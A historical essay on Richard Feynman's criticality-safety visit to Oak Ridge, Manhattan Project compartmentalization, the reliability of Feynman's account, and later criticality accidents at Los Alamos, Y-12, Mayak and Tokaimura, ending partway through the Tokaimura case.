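# Feynman at Oak Ridge and the Safety Costs of Secrecy

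## Uranium and secrecy in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The United States Army ran it from 1942, under General Leslie Groves. Factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced its enriched uranium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. In *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk about his years at the laboratory, the physicist Richard Feynman described going to Oak Ridge to warn the staff that enough enriched uranium, stored close together or dissolved in water, can start a nuclear chain reaction by itself. Secrecy had hidden this danger from them. The Army wanted to keep the physics out of the plants, but Feynman insisted on explaining it because he thought people could not obey safety rules they did not understand.

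### How a chain reaction starts

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. More than 99 percent is uranium-238, and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enriched uranium contains a larger share of uranium-235 than natural uranium does.

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while others escape through the surface of the material or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. Physicists write k for the average number of neutrons from one splitting that go on to cause another. If k is below 1, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last and the reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, the reaction sustains itself and the material is "critical". If k is above 1, the reaction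 grows. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can become critical in a given shape, concentration and surroundings. Stray neutrons are always present, so the reaction can start without a deliberate trigger.

There is little warning as k approaches the threshold of 1. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) gives the relation experimenters use, M = 1/(1 − k), where M is the factor by which the material multiplies neutrons from an outside source. At k = 0.5, M is 2, at 0.9 it is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. Someone stacking boxes without a neutron counter would notice nothing at k = 0.9, and a few more boxes could raise k past 1. The result is a criticality accident, an unplanned chain reaction. It releases a burst of radiation that can kill people nearby, as happened at Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946, but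 it usually causes no large explosion, because the heat makes the material expand or boil, which lowers k.

### Shape, surroundings and spacing

Neutrons arise throughout a piece of uranium but escape only through its surface. A sphere has the least surface for its volume, so it gives the smallest critical volume for bare material (Stratton, *Criticality Data and Factors Affecting Criticality of Single Homogeneous Units*, 1967). Flattening the same metal lets more neutrons escape. A sheet of highly enriched uranium under water must be at least 1.4 centimeters thick to go critical, however wide it is (Paxton and Pruvost, *Critical Dimensions of Systems Containing 235U, 239Pu, and 233U*, 1987). Liquids are dangerous because they change shape when they move. In a 1959 accident at an Idaho chemical plant, uranium solution surged from a vessel of safe shape into one of unsafe shape (Atomic Energy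 Commission, *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970*, 1971).

Surroundings affect how much uranium is needed to go critical, because many materials reflect escaping neutrons back into it. In Stratton's tabulated measurements, a bare sphere of highly enriched metal went critical with 48.7 kilograms of uranium-235, while a sphere under water needed 21.8 kilograms. Concrete floors and human bodies also reflect neutrons.

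Two containers that are each safe alone can be dangerous side by side, since neutrons leaving one enter the other. Moving them apart helps because fewer neutrons from one reach the other, but what fills the gap also matters a good deal. Paxton and Pruvost describe an Oak Ridge experiment with hollow metal cylinders of uranium enriched to only 1.95 percent. A solid block of this metal cannot go critical at any size, but ten of the cylinders, weighing 442 kilograms each, did go critical when they stood about 2.5 centimeters apart in water.

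The other standard remedy is to add a substance that absorbs neutrons. Cadmium does this without splitting, so adding it to a uranium solution holds k down. Feynman prescribed cadmium for Oak Ridge, along with more space between the boxes. Absorbers can be very strong. *Piles of piles* (2020), a history of wartime reactors, recounts how xenon, a neutron-absorbing gas that builds up as uranium splits, crippled the first large reactor at Hanford, Washington, when it started up in September 1944.

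### Why water matters so much

Water slows neutrons as well as reflecting them. Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at great speed, and a slow neutron is far more likely than a fast one to split uranium-235. A hydrogen nucleus weighs almost the same as a neutron, so a neutron that hits the hydrogen in water loses speed quickly, much as one billiard ball does when it hits another. A substance that slows neutrons is called a moderator.

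Paxton and Pruvost reproduce calculations that show the effect growing in a ball of highly enriched uranium oxide surrounded by water. When dry, the ball needs 39 kilograms of uranium-235 to go critical. It needs 25 kilograms when water makes up half its volume, and 5.4 when water makes up nine-tenths. The radius grows only from 10.2 to 11.3 centimeters as water replaces most of the uranium. More dilution reduces the critical mass further, but only up to a point, because hydrogen also absorbs some neutrons. Below about 12 grams of uranium-235 per liter, no volume of solution can go critical.

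The minimum therefore lies between dry metal and very weak solution. The European Nuclear Society's *Critical mass* gives values for uranium-235 at the best dilution, and the table lists them beside those for metal.

| Form of the uranium-235 (sphere) | Critical mass | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Metal, bare | 46.7 kg | European Nuclear Society |
| Metal, with water around it | 22.8 kg | Paxton and Pruvost |
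| Water solution, bare | 1.42 kg | European Nuclear Society |
| Water solution, with water around it | 0.784 kg | European Nuclear Society |

Feynman told his audience that in water the chain reaction takes less than a tenth as much material, then corrected himself: "no, a hundredth". Less than a tenth is correct, but a hundredth overstates the difference. A bare solution needs about 1/33 as much uranium-235 as bare metal, or about 1/29 when both are surrounded by water. Even comparing bare metal with a solution surrounded by water, the pairing most favorable to his claim, gives only 1/60.

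He may have had wartime numbers in mind. Stratton reports that calculations in early 1943 put the bare critical mass of pure uranium-235 at 60 kilograms, and that the first reactor to run on a uranium solution, at Los Alamos, went critical on May 9, 1944, with 565 grams. The ratio is 1 to 106, but the two masses are not directly comparable because the reactor had a beryllium oxide reflector and the metal in the calculation had none. The larger figure also could not be checked directly at the time, since Hutchinson and colleagues note that no one assembled a bare critical mass of uranium-235 until 1951.

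The exact fraction hardly matters for safety. A factory manager who believed that danger began at tens of kilograms would have been wrong by a factor of about thirty once the uranium was in water. In the Atomic Energy Commission's list of later accidents, runaway reactions in bare metal spheres involved 53 or 54 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, while one solution went critical at Los Alamos in 1949 with about 1 kilogram of uranium-235 and another at Oak Ridge in 1958 with 2.5 kilograms.

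### What people at Oak Ridge knew

Oak Ridge existed to enrich uranium for the bomb. Its largest plants were K-25, which forced uranium gas through porous barriers, and Y-12, which separated the isotopes with magnets. The Army kept this purpose secret from almost everyone. According to Smith, the Y-12 historian, the governor of Tennessee received official notice only in July 1943 that the federal government had taken nearly 60,000 acres of the state, and even then nobody told him why.

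Inside the plants, people of lower rank knew less about the work. Feynman recalled that the "higher people" knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked or how powerful it would be, and that those under them did not know what they were doing at all. This is one man's memory, but the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, also reports that most workers had no exact knowledge of what their own plant made. Officials gave employees of the electromagnetic plant, Y-12, a plausible but false account of the process and the product, and said they were sharing it only to help people do their jobs. Anyone who tried to work out the hazards from that account would have started from false premises. The historian Alex Wellerstein guessed that perhaps 1 percent of employees across the whole project knew before Hiroshima that the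 goal was an atomic weapon, a figure Shapin (2021) repeats in *Loose Talk*.

This policy of dividing up secret information is called compartmentalization. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, people could receive information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as their jobs required. Regulations also called for small teams that neither inspected nor discussed one another's work. Earlier civilian managers had applied such rules mainly to research. The Army extended them to nearly everything, splitting up factory blueprints so that no one person could infer much from them and spreading orders for raw materials among several suppliers.

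Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". Each man, he wrote, should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". Read literally, the rule would have let a chemical operator learn about neutrons, since handling uranium solution safely is surely part of the job. But it left open who decides what a job requires, and an officer who had never heard of neutron moderation could not have known that the operator needed to learn about it.

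The Army had serious reasons for secrecy. It wanted to keep Germany and Japan ignorant of the program, avoid spurring Germany to speed up its own, prevent spying and sabotage, and preserve surprise for the bomb's first use. Groves, the policy's chief defender, later said that telling people only what their jobs required raised efficiency by making them "stick to their knitting". Some scientists also sought secrecy. Refugee physicists tried in 1939 to persuade colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission, and by 1940 a scientific committee had convinced most American researchers to withhold sensitive papers.

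### Los Alamos, leaks and spies

The National Counterintelligence Center records scientists' complaints about the system. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, told Congress after the war that the bomb could have come eighteen months earlier, because one half of a key insight had been "in a different compartment" from the other. That figure can't be tested. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, saying the policy amounted to working with three hands tied behind one's back. James Franck, another physicist on the project, granted in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be unrelenting, but said the policy had wasted talent and time. These scientists objected to the policy's effects on speed and morale, not on safety.

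At Los Alamos the scientists won much of the argument. According to Shapin, Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, told Groves that technical progress depended on people talking freely across specialties. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* reports that written material then went to anyone whose work it would help, Oppenheimer left conversation unregulated, and the scientific staff met at a weekly colloquium. Groves complained that the colloquium covered too much of the project. Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale, and they agreed to admit scientists but not technicians.

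This openness did not extend to all staff. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein, in a review for Inference (2021), quotes Wellerstein's account of a badge scheme in which technicians and secretaries with red badges could know a great deal about their own tasks but nothing beyond them, while guards with yellow badges could learn no classified information at all. Groves also forbade discussion of engineering details at Oak Ridge, although, in the Department of Energy's judgment, Los Alamos vitally needed such information. The people who best understood how uranium behaves in water were therefore not supposed to discuss the plants handling it.

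The fear of leaks had a basis. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* cites the project's declassified official history, which counts more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorized people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, Protestant ministers in the South preached on the devastating energy in uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a Bible college's harmless pamphlet. These totals reflect the extent of the Army's investigations more than the harm the leaks did. The Army found no German espionage against the project during the war.

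The worst Soviet espionage came from Los Alamos, the laboratory where people talked most freely. Klaus Fuchs was a German-born physicist who had joined the Communist Party as a student and fled to England in 1933. By 1942, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, he had offered his services to the Soviet embassy in London. He came to Los Alamos with the British scientific mission and handed over details of the bomb's construction, including sketches and dimensions. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist there, separately passed on design information that confirmed and supplemented what Fuchs supplied. Army investigators learned of the spying at Los Alamos only after the war.

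Stricter compartmentalization might not have stopped Fuchs. He worked on the theory of the bomb, so he would have had access to much of what he betrayed under any need-to-know rule. Soviet agents also found sources at the project's laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago. The divisions between sites do seem to have limited the damage where they held. Shapin notes that Fuchs apparently knew little about how the project produced plutonium, which was done at other sites.

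## What Feynman said happened at Oak Ridge

The divisions that kept Fuchs from learning much about plutonium production also kept the Oak Ridge staff from learning about neutrons. In his talk, Feynman described how this gap was discovered and what it took to close it. At the time of the episode, he was a physicist in his mid-twenties leading a small group of theorists at Los Alamos.

### The green water

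Feynman said the trouble began with bad measurements. Chemists at Oak Ridge were practicing how to purify uranium for a big new plant, while one experimental machine supplied tiny amounts of uranium-235. They had to measure how much uranium-235 each sample held, but their results were wrong even after Los Alamos sent instructions. Emilio Segrè, who led the Los Alamos group that studied radioactivity, decided he had to go and watch. The Army objected that its policy was to keep all Los Alamos information in one place, but Segrè insisted and went.

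Walking through the plant, he saw workers wheeling a large bottle of green liquid, a solution of uranium nitrate. He asked whether they planned to handle it the same way once it was purified. They said yes and saw no reason not to. "Won't it explode?" he asked, and the question astonished them. According to Feynman, the Army took their alarm as proof that it should never have let any information reach them.

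Army officers had considered the danger, but the only figure they had was roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb would need (20 kilograms "or whatever it was", Feynman said). They reasoned that the plant would never hold that much purified material. They did not know how much less is dangerous in water, because they had been given the figure without the conditions under which it applied.

Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the entire plant and note where material would collect under the process as designed, while Los Alamos calculated how much material could safely come together. Robert Christy, another theorist, worked on water solutions, and Feynman's group worked on dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to take the results to Oak Ridge, but he caught pneumonia. Feynman went instead, on his first airplane flight, with the secret papers strapped to his back.

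Feynman first looked at everything without commenting. The situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room but missed another lot on the other side of the wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so lots in separate rooms can act together in a chain reaction. That night he went over the dangerous places and the remedies, cadmium and wider spacing, which he thought were rather easy.

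### The colonel's five minutes

A big meeting followed the next day. Before Feynman left Los Alamos, Oppenheimer had named several technically able people at Oak Ridge, including Julian Webb. He told Feynman to make sure that they attended and that they understood how to make the plant safe. If they were missing, Feynman was to say that "Los Alamos cannot accept the responsibility for the safety of the Oak Ridge plant" until they were present.

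The people Oppenheimer wanted were there, along with company managers and generals. The obstacle was an order from a colonel, whom Feynman did not name. Feynman's escort, a Lieutenant Zumwalt, told him that the colonel wanted him to explain how to stay safe but not how neutrons work.

Feynman replied that it was "impossible for them to obey a bunch of rules" without understanding how the thing worked. He then used the sentence Oppenheimer had given him with a new condition, saying that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility unless he could inform the staff fully. The lieutenant took this to the colonel, who asked for five minutes, thought at the window, and told Feynman to go ahead. Feynman said he admired how quickly the colonel decided, since he himself could never decide anything important in any length of time.

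Feynman explained to the Oak Ridge staff how neutrons work, including why slow ones are dangerous and why cadmium and spacing matter. This was elementary at Los Alamos, but he said his listeners had never heard any of it. They decided to set up small groups to do their own calculations, and they began redesigning the plant that would handle the separated uranium. The plant's chemical engineers and construction designers took part.

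A few months later they asked him back to check the finished design. Two engineers led him quickly through a stack of blueprints. They had arranged the pipes to prevent uranium from piling up if any one valve got stuck. Feynman could not read the drawings, and he had waited too long to ask about one symbol, a square with a cross in it, which he thought might be a window. He pointed to one and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck, expecting them to correct him. The engineers traced the lines up and down the sheets, looked at each other, told him he was absolutely right, and then rolled up the blueprints and left.

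### What the usual summary gets wrong

Popular retellings present this as a rescue. The blogger robertlovespi writes in *How Richard Feynman Saved Eastern Tennessee from Getting Nuked* that the first nuclear explosion in history almost happened by accident in Tennessee, and that one man prevented it. Institutional accounts are more restrained. The National Park Service writes in *Manhattan Project Scientists Richard P Feynman* that he went to Oak Ridge briefly to help with safety measures, and a profile by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History adds that he helped engineers calculate safe storage. Those short accounts omit the argument with the colonel over how much the staff could be told.

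Nothing had gone wrong at Oak Ridge when Segrè raised the alarm, and Feynman reported no accident afterward. Segrè's question about the green bottle concerned how the staff would handle purified material later.

Feynman asked only to explain how the hazard works. The lecture he described is about neutrons and storage, and includes nothing about how to build a bomb or what the uranium was for. He blurred this distinction when he said the colonel had to decide whether to allow "information as to how the bomb works" into the plant. The colonel did have a decision to make, because some of the physics is the same, but a person can learn why two boxes of uranium should not touch without learning how a weapon is assembled.

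Feynman's audience was the managers, engineers and officers at the meeting. When he spoke of people who could not obey rules without understanding them, he meant those who would write the plant's rules and design its pipes. He did not say whether anyone later explained neutrons to the workers wheeling the bottles. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what operators need to know.

Oppenheimer had already told Feynman to make sure that the able people at Oak Ridge understood. Feynman's own contribution was to insist on this when an officer told him to give them only instructions.

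### Why the visits worked

Several things went right at Oak Ridge, and some of them have little to do with the moral people usually draw from the story, that nobody follows rules well without knowing the reasons for them.

- No one person had held both halves of the danger. Los Alamos knew how uranium behaves in water but not how the plant stored it, while the plant's staff knew where the bottles stood but not what neutrons would do inside them. Information could have flowed either way to fix this. Segrè spotted the problem simply by walking in with the physics already in his head.

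- Rules cover the situations that their author pictured. A storekeeper whose only instruction was to space out the boxes in a room could obey it in two adjoining rooms and never think about the wall between them. Someone who knows that neutrons go through walls has a reason to look. This comes closest to Feynman's stated opinion, though he put it more strongly and gave no argument for it.

- Engineers who knew the physics could calculate for themselves. Feynman worked out an approximate method, erring on the safe side, that let them estimate on the spot how much material they could store in various arrangements. They no longer had to send every new vessel or layout to Los Alamos for an answer.

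- Outsiders inspected the plant, against the Army's first instinct. Segrè caught the bottle and Feynman the boxes behind the wall. The stuck valve is the most instructive case, because by then the engineers understood the hazard and had designed against exactly that kind of failure. They still missed one, and a visitor who could not read the drawing led them to it.

- Someone had the standing to withhold approval. A physicist in his twenties could not overrule a colonel, but he could say that Los Alamos would not vouch for the plant, and Oppenheimer had authorized him to say it.

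Only the points about unforeseen situations and independent calculation require understanding from the plant's own staff. An inspector who had the right knowledge, could refuse approval, and came often enough could have removed many of the same hazards even if everyone else stayed ignorant. Feynman's success does not show how much the lecture added, because no one tried the colonel's alternative of giving the staff only the rules.

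### How far the account can be trusted

Feynman gave the talk in 1975 at the University of California, Santa Barbara, as one of nine lectures of Los Alamos reminiscences. Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science* printed an adapted text in 1976. The lectures came out as a book in 1980, edited by the Santa Barbara historian Lawrence Badash and two colleagues, and most readers know the story from Feynman's 1985 memoir, *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* All these versions go back to Feynman's own telling, so their agreement doesn't corroborate it. The talk was also a comic performance. In *Feynman on Los Alamos*, a less edited text, he answers the audience's laughter by promising that he has "lots funnier yet".

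Feynman gave no date for the visit. The best clue is Christy's illness. Christy said in a 1994 interview (*Robert F. Christy Oral History Interview*) that he caught pneumonia after a skiing trip and was out of action for several weeks, which suggests winter. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, which leaves the winters of 1943–44 and 1944–45. Feynman's remark that Oak Ridge was only beginning to get traces of uranium-235 fits the earlier winter. The later one looks more likely, because on his inspection he recorded drums of 300, 600 and 3,000 gallons, far too large for an experiment.

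Christy's testimony is weak evidence for the rest of Feynman's account. He had forgotten he was due to go to Oak Ridge until the interviewer told him what Feynman had written, and he called the matter "Feynman's story". He also said he had not really headed a group, so he may have done the water calculations largely alone, though Feynman credited them to a team.

*A Mind Always in Motion* (1993), Segrè's posthumous autobiography, is much better support. Segrè recalled that Oppenheimer sent him to Oak Ridge at short notice and that Richard Dodson went with him. Nobody had checked whether enough enriched uranium might collect somewhere in the process to start a nuclear reaction, and Segrè blamed compartmentalization for the local chemists' failure to consider it. He and Dodson found several spots that were "outright dangerous" and corrected them. Segrè's widow wrote that she and Segrè spent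 months checking details and dates against his notes and letters, which gives the book more weight than most memoirs. However, his account may not be wholly independent of Feynman's, since his preface names Feynman among the physicists who had already published their recollections.

The two accounts agree about the danger, its cause and Segrè's inspection, but differ on much of the rest. Segrè does not mention failed assays, a green bottle or Feynman. In his version, he went to check on safety from the start and found hazards in the plant as it stood, whereas the question Feynman attributes to him was about material still to come. Perhaps Segrè remembered only the tour that Oppenheimer ordered by telegram after the episode with the bottle, but neither man's text confirms this.

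In Segrè's version, he had orders not to reveal secret information, but he thought it better to stretch the secrecy rules than to risk a nuclear disaster. If he did stretch them, some people at Oak Ridge had heard part of the physics before Feynman arrived and amazed them with it.

Wartime correspondence suggests that the episode began in yet another way. A plant superintendent at the Tennessee Eastman Corporation, which ran Y-12, wrote that the 9207 area had no provision for stopping a reaction if an unsafe quantity of material came together by accident. He asked whether to install some kind of advanced fire-extinguishing equipment. The letter reached Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer brought in Segrè and others before the problem passed to Feynman. It supports a small detail in Feynman's talk, since his "building 90-207" is evidently 9207, at Y-12. Segrè's description of the magnetic separators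 also fits Y-12.

The letter shows that the ignorance at Oak Ridge was real but less complete than Feynman later made it sound when he said that the people there "had not paid any attention to the safety at all". At least one manager knew that an unsafe quantity existed and worried about it, though he seems not to have understood how a runaway reaction behaves, since he thought of it as something like a fire. Feynman answered that cadmium salts or boron might help but that the reaction could outpace any chemical. He also judged a few of the plant's procedures too conservative, so some precautions must already have existed.

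The official history of Los Alamos, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), adds little about the visit. It lists Feynman as head of the group for diffusion problems, the study of how neutrons spread through material, so he was a natural choice for the job. The chapter on the theorists' work from August 1944 to August 1945 has no entry on safety at Oak Ridge. The omission means little, because the chapter is about designing the bomb and security rules forced some deletions from the history.

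The same chapter gives an idea of how rough the safety figures may have been. Feynman's group predicted the critical size of assemblies made of uranium hydride, a compound of uranium and hydrogen, and the first experiments differed from the prediction by about 50 percent. Hawkins and colleagues report that the theorists blamed uncertain nuclear data more than their methods, but were not sure. Christy's calculation of the critical mass for the solution reactor at Los Alamos was within a few percent, but he said that such close agreement is largely luck. Oak Ridge could not yet check such figures by experiment. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *A Safety Analysis of the Oak Ridge Critical Experiments Facility* dates the first critical experiments there to late 1945, after the war. Engineers who set limits by calculation alone needed wide margins and an explanation of why the margins were necessary.

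Records from Oak Ridge do not confirm the small calculating groups that Feynman said his listeners set up. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Oak Ridge Critical Experiment Facility (Building 9213)* describes a research group that Dixon Callihan set up to find safe limits for uranium, but he began that work only in late 1945, and it was for the gaseous diffusion process rather than for Y-12.

Feynman is the only source for the scenes that give the story its moral. Neither Segrè nor Christy described the colonel's order, the refusal, the five minutes at the window or the lecture, and there is no other witness to the stuck valve. Feynman introduced the valve story by saying that nobody would believe it but swearing it was true. The exchange with the colonel is more plausible because it fits the Army's policy and the secrecy orders that Segrè remembered, but Feynman reconstructed the wording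 as a storyteller thirty years later.

Feynman's boldest claim, that "the plant would have blown up if nobody had paid attention to this problem", has the least evidence behind it. Elsewhere in the talk he described the danger as a reaction that makes radioactivity and kills people nearby. That is a criticality accident, which would probably have left the buildings standing. Segrè, who had inspected the plant before him, wrote only that bad luck might have brought a real catastrophe. The superintendent, Oppenheimer, Segrè, Dodson and Christy had also all been paying attention to the problem before Feynman boarded the airplane. The evidence supports a serious risk of deaths at Y-12, but not the claim that Feynman single-handedly averted a nuclear explosion.

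## Other evidence on whether understanding makes work safer

Feynman told a second story about secrecy in the same talk, and people retelling it can easily confuse it with the one about Oak Ridge. In it, young technicians at Los Alamos worked much faster after he told them what their work was for.

### The computing group

Predicting how much energy a bomb would release took more arithmetic than people with desk calculators could manage. Los Alamos filled a room with IBM punched-card machines, business equipment that added, multiplied and sorted numbers on cards. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, ranks it among the most advanced installations of its kind during the war. The Army staffed it with young men picked out of high school for their engineering ability. It told them nothing about what the numbers meant, and they finished three problems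 in nine months.

Feynman then took over the group. Oppenheimer got the security officers' permission for Feynman to explain the work in a lecture, and Feynman recalled a "complete transformation". The technicians invented better methods, worked nights without supervision and finished nine problems in three months. They had previously finished a third of a problem a month, so their output rose ninefold.

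Feynman said that all he had to do was tell them, but his own account suggests other causes of the group's higher output. The previous head, Stanley Frankel, had designed the system but then became absorbed in making a machine print tables of arctangents, which the laboratory already had, and stopped supervising anyone. The group therefore got an attentive manager at the same time as the lecture. It also began running two or three problems through the machines at once, on cards of different colors, which raises the number finished each month even if no single problem goes faster.

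Los Alamos National Laboratory, citing the biographer James Gleick, says the time per calculation fell from three months to less than three weeks. This may be the same count in another form, since three problems in nine months is three months each. When Christy remarked near the end of the war that a problem took only two or three weeks, Feynman answered that each one took much longer but the group ran them in parallel. Christy also put the output at nearly two problems a month, which would make the gain a little under sixfold.

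The lecture probably helped. Later, working against a deadline, the technicians noticed that an error on one card spread only to neighboring cards with each cycle. They corrected it by running a small deck of ten cards around the error while the full deck of fifty kept going. But this method required knowing how the arithmetic fit together, which Feynman could have taught them without mentioning a bomb. A wrongly punched card also could not expose anyone to radiation. The story is evidence about motivation and speed but has no direct bearing on safety.

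Kenneth Ford, a physicist who worked on the hydrogen bomb, described a contrasting case in a letter to Inference (2021). In 1951–52 he worked nights in Washington, using a government computer called the SEAC to calculate how the fuel would burn in the first hydrogen bomb test. He needed an assistant but had no time to get one a security clearance. The young man he hired operated the machine and handled its output with "no real idea" of what they were calculating. Ford told him only that the work concerned national security and was very important.

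Ford reported no trouble with this arrangement, though he did not say how well the assistant worked. Perhaps much of the motivation comes from knowing that a job matters, even without knowing what the job is. The assistant also worked for someone who understood the whole calculation, while Feynman's technicians ran their calculations at night on their own.

### Two physicists who understood the danger

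Criticality accidents are a better test of Feynman's claim that people cannot obey rules they do not understand. Two deaths at Los Alamos show that understanding is not enough to keep people safe, though Feynman did not claim that it was. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, both physicists there, died within a year of each other after experiments with the same 6.2-kilogram plutonium core.

On August 21, 1945, Daghlian was stacking bricks of tungsten carbide, which reflects neutrons, around the core by hand, with only a guard present. As he held the last brick over the stack, his neutron counters showed that adding it would take the assembly past critical. He pulled his hand back, but the brick slipped and fell onto the middle of the stack. He received about 510 rem of radiation, a dose that often kills, and died 28 days later. Daghlian knew what the brick would do and had read his instruments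 correctly, but his safety still depended on not dropping it.

Slotin's accident happened on May 21, 1946, during a demonstration requested by a colleague who was going to do similar experiments. Slotin lowered a beryllium shell over the core with one edge resting on the tip of a screwdriver, and the shell dropped. He flipped it off almost at once, which stopped the reaction, but he died nine days later. Seven other people in the room received radiation doses.

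*Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reprints a report that Raemer Schreiber, a physicist in the room, wrote a week after Slotin's accident. Slotin had offered to do the assembly "in about two minutes", and Schreiber had joked that at that speed he would leave. Slotin had set up monitors and wedges to catch the shell if it slipped, but they failed. Schreiber thought the existing rules had been "nominally complied with". He held most of the people present equally responsible, because they knew enough to object but had said nothing.

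Schreiber did not think new rules would prevent the next accident. He wanted several people to see each plan in advance, any one of whom could veto it, and observers to stop anything hazardous. He also suggested moving people to other work as soon as they stopped being nervous. These proposals assume that experts grow careless and need others to check them.

Malenfant, writing fifty years later, put more of the blame on management. He found no evidence that anyone had codified procedures, and he called managers negligent for not requiring effective safety controls after the earlier accidents. After Daghlian's death, the laboratory had forbidden people to do hazardous experiments alone. Seven other people were with Slotin, but their presence did not prevent his accident, and it put them within range of the radiation. The laboratory then suspended assembly by hand until it could build a facility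 for doing such experiments by remote control.

Wartime haste does not explain the deaths of Daghlian and Slotin. Daghlian's accident happened six days after Japan announced its surrender, and Slotin's came nine months later, although *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (Stratton, 1967) placed both deaths in the rushed period near the end of the war. Secrecy does not explain them either, since both men knew the physics.

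### Y-12 in 1958

Y-12, the plant Feynman had visited, had a criticality accident on June 16, 1958. The Y-12 National Security Complex calls it the first industrial criticality accident in the United States. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), a joint American and Russian update of Stratton's review, gives the fullest account.

By then the plant's designers had applied the physics by storing uranium solution in pipes five inches wide, too narrow for the intended solutions to go critical. Workers had taken three of these pipes apart to clean them for an inventory and were about to fill them with water to check for leaks. Meanwhile a neighboring wing had restarted production, and its uranium solution was seeping through a valve into one of the pipes.

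During the night a supervisor twice found uranium solution in a connected glass tube, had it drained and closed a valve. He did not write this in the log, and accounts conflict on whether he told the supervisor who relieved him. The day shift assumed that the pipes held only water and drained them into a 55-gallon drum, but the uranium came out first. The drum was about 22 inches across, wide enough for the solution to go critical, which it did with about 2.1 kilograms of uranium-235 in 56 liters.

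An operator with six years' experience in uranium processing stood by the drum to watch for anything unusual. The reaction started about fifteen minutes after the drain was opened, and the investigators never learned why he missed the yellow color of the solution. He noticed fumes, stepped away and saw a blue flash. An alarm sounded and everyone left promptly. Eight people received significant doses, the highest 461 rem, and none died of acute radiation sickness. McLaughlin and colleagues credit the orderly evacuation with saving at least one life.

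Secrecy played no evident part. The day shift would not have learned from a lecture on neutrons that a valve was leaking, though such a lecture might have made the night supervisor more likely to write down what he had found. The plant lacked both a reliable way to pass on that information and a drum narrow enough to be safe whatever came out of the pipes.

### Mayak

Mayak was a secret Soviet complex that produced plutonium for bombs. On March 15, 1953, two operators there used hoses to move plutonium solution from two vessels into a third, which the log listed as empty. The written rules allowed no more than 500 grams of plutonium in any vessel and forbade putting any solution in the two they were emptying. The planned transfer would have put 624 grams in the third vessel, which was over the limit but probably not enough to go critical. However, someone had already moved five liters of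 solution into it without recording it. The total came to about 848 grams, and investigators later calculated that 825 would have been enough to go critical.

One operator saw the solution foam and felt that the vessel had become hot. Neither operator realized that a chain reaction had occurred. They moved the solution back into one of the vessels it had come from. This could have restarted the reaction but did not, because some of the solution had escaped into a vacuum trap. They told no one and went on with the shift, taking another 614 grams of plutonium into a single vessel. Two days later the operator who had stood beside the third vessel fell ill, and he eventually lost both legs.

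McLaughlin and colleagues report that nobody had trained these operators in criticality safety and that the building had no criticality alarm. Secrecy may have contributed to the lack of training, but they do not say so. They write that before this accident Soviet plants used vessels of unsafe shape almost everywhere to maximize production.

This case fits Feynman's claim, since the operators routinely broke unambiguous rules whose purpose they didn't know. Mayak's next accident, on April 21, 1957, fits it badly. An operator, also untrained in criticality, was filtering uranium and kept to the limit of 800 grams a batch. Over many batches, however, uranium had formed a crust inside a vessel that was hard to see into. Investigators later recovered 3.06 kilograms of uranium-235 from it. Two months before the accident, the plant had replaced mechanical cleaning of the vessels with an acid rinse,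 which probably let the crust grow. The operator, who had followed inadequate rules, died twelve days after the accident. Understanding the hazard mattered most for the people who changed the cleaning method.

Mayak responded by setting up experiments to measure critical quantities directly. On January 2, 1958, a specialist team finished one and began draining the solution into small, safe bottles, as the procedure required. Because the job was tedious and they judged the remaining solution to be far from critical, three of them unbolted the vessel and lifted it to pour out the rest. The solution had been lying in a wide, shallow layer, from which neutrons escape easily. Moving the vessel changed the solution's shape, the experimenters' bodies reflected neutrons back into it, and it went critical. All three died within a week, and a fourth person nearby later lost her sight.

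McLaughlin and colleagues call the team knowledgeable, but one of the causes they list is that its members did not appreciate how much a change of shape matters in such a shallow layer. The members' general knowledge of criticality had made them confident enough to improvise, but they lacked the specific fact they needed.

### Tokaimura

The accident at Tokaimura, Japan, on September 30, 1999, happened in a commercial fuel plant run by JCO, decades after the relevant physics had been published. Three workers were preparing a solution of uranium enriched to 18.8 percent. The rules limited each batch to 2.4 kilograms of uranium, and the government license required them to store the solution in narrow columns.

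The company had already departed from the license by having workers dissolve the uranium in steel buckets, which saved about an hour. The workers went further and poured the solution into a wide precipitation tank instead of the storage columns, because the drain under the columns was only about 10 centimeters above the floor, which made it awkward to fill the product containers. They kept to the limit when dissolving each batch but then combined the batches in the tank. It went critical when they had almost finished adding the seventh batch and it held almost seven times the limit for one batch.

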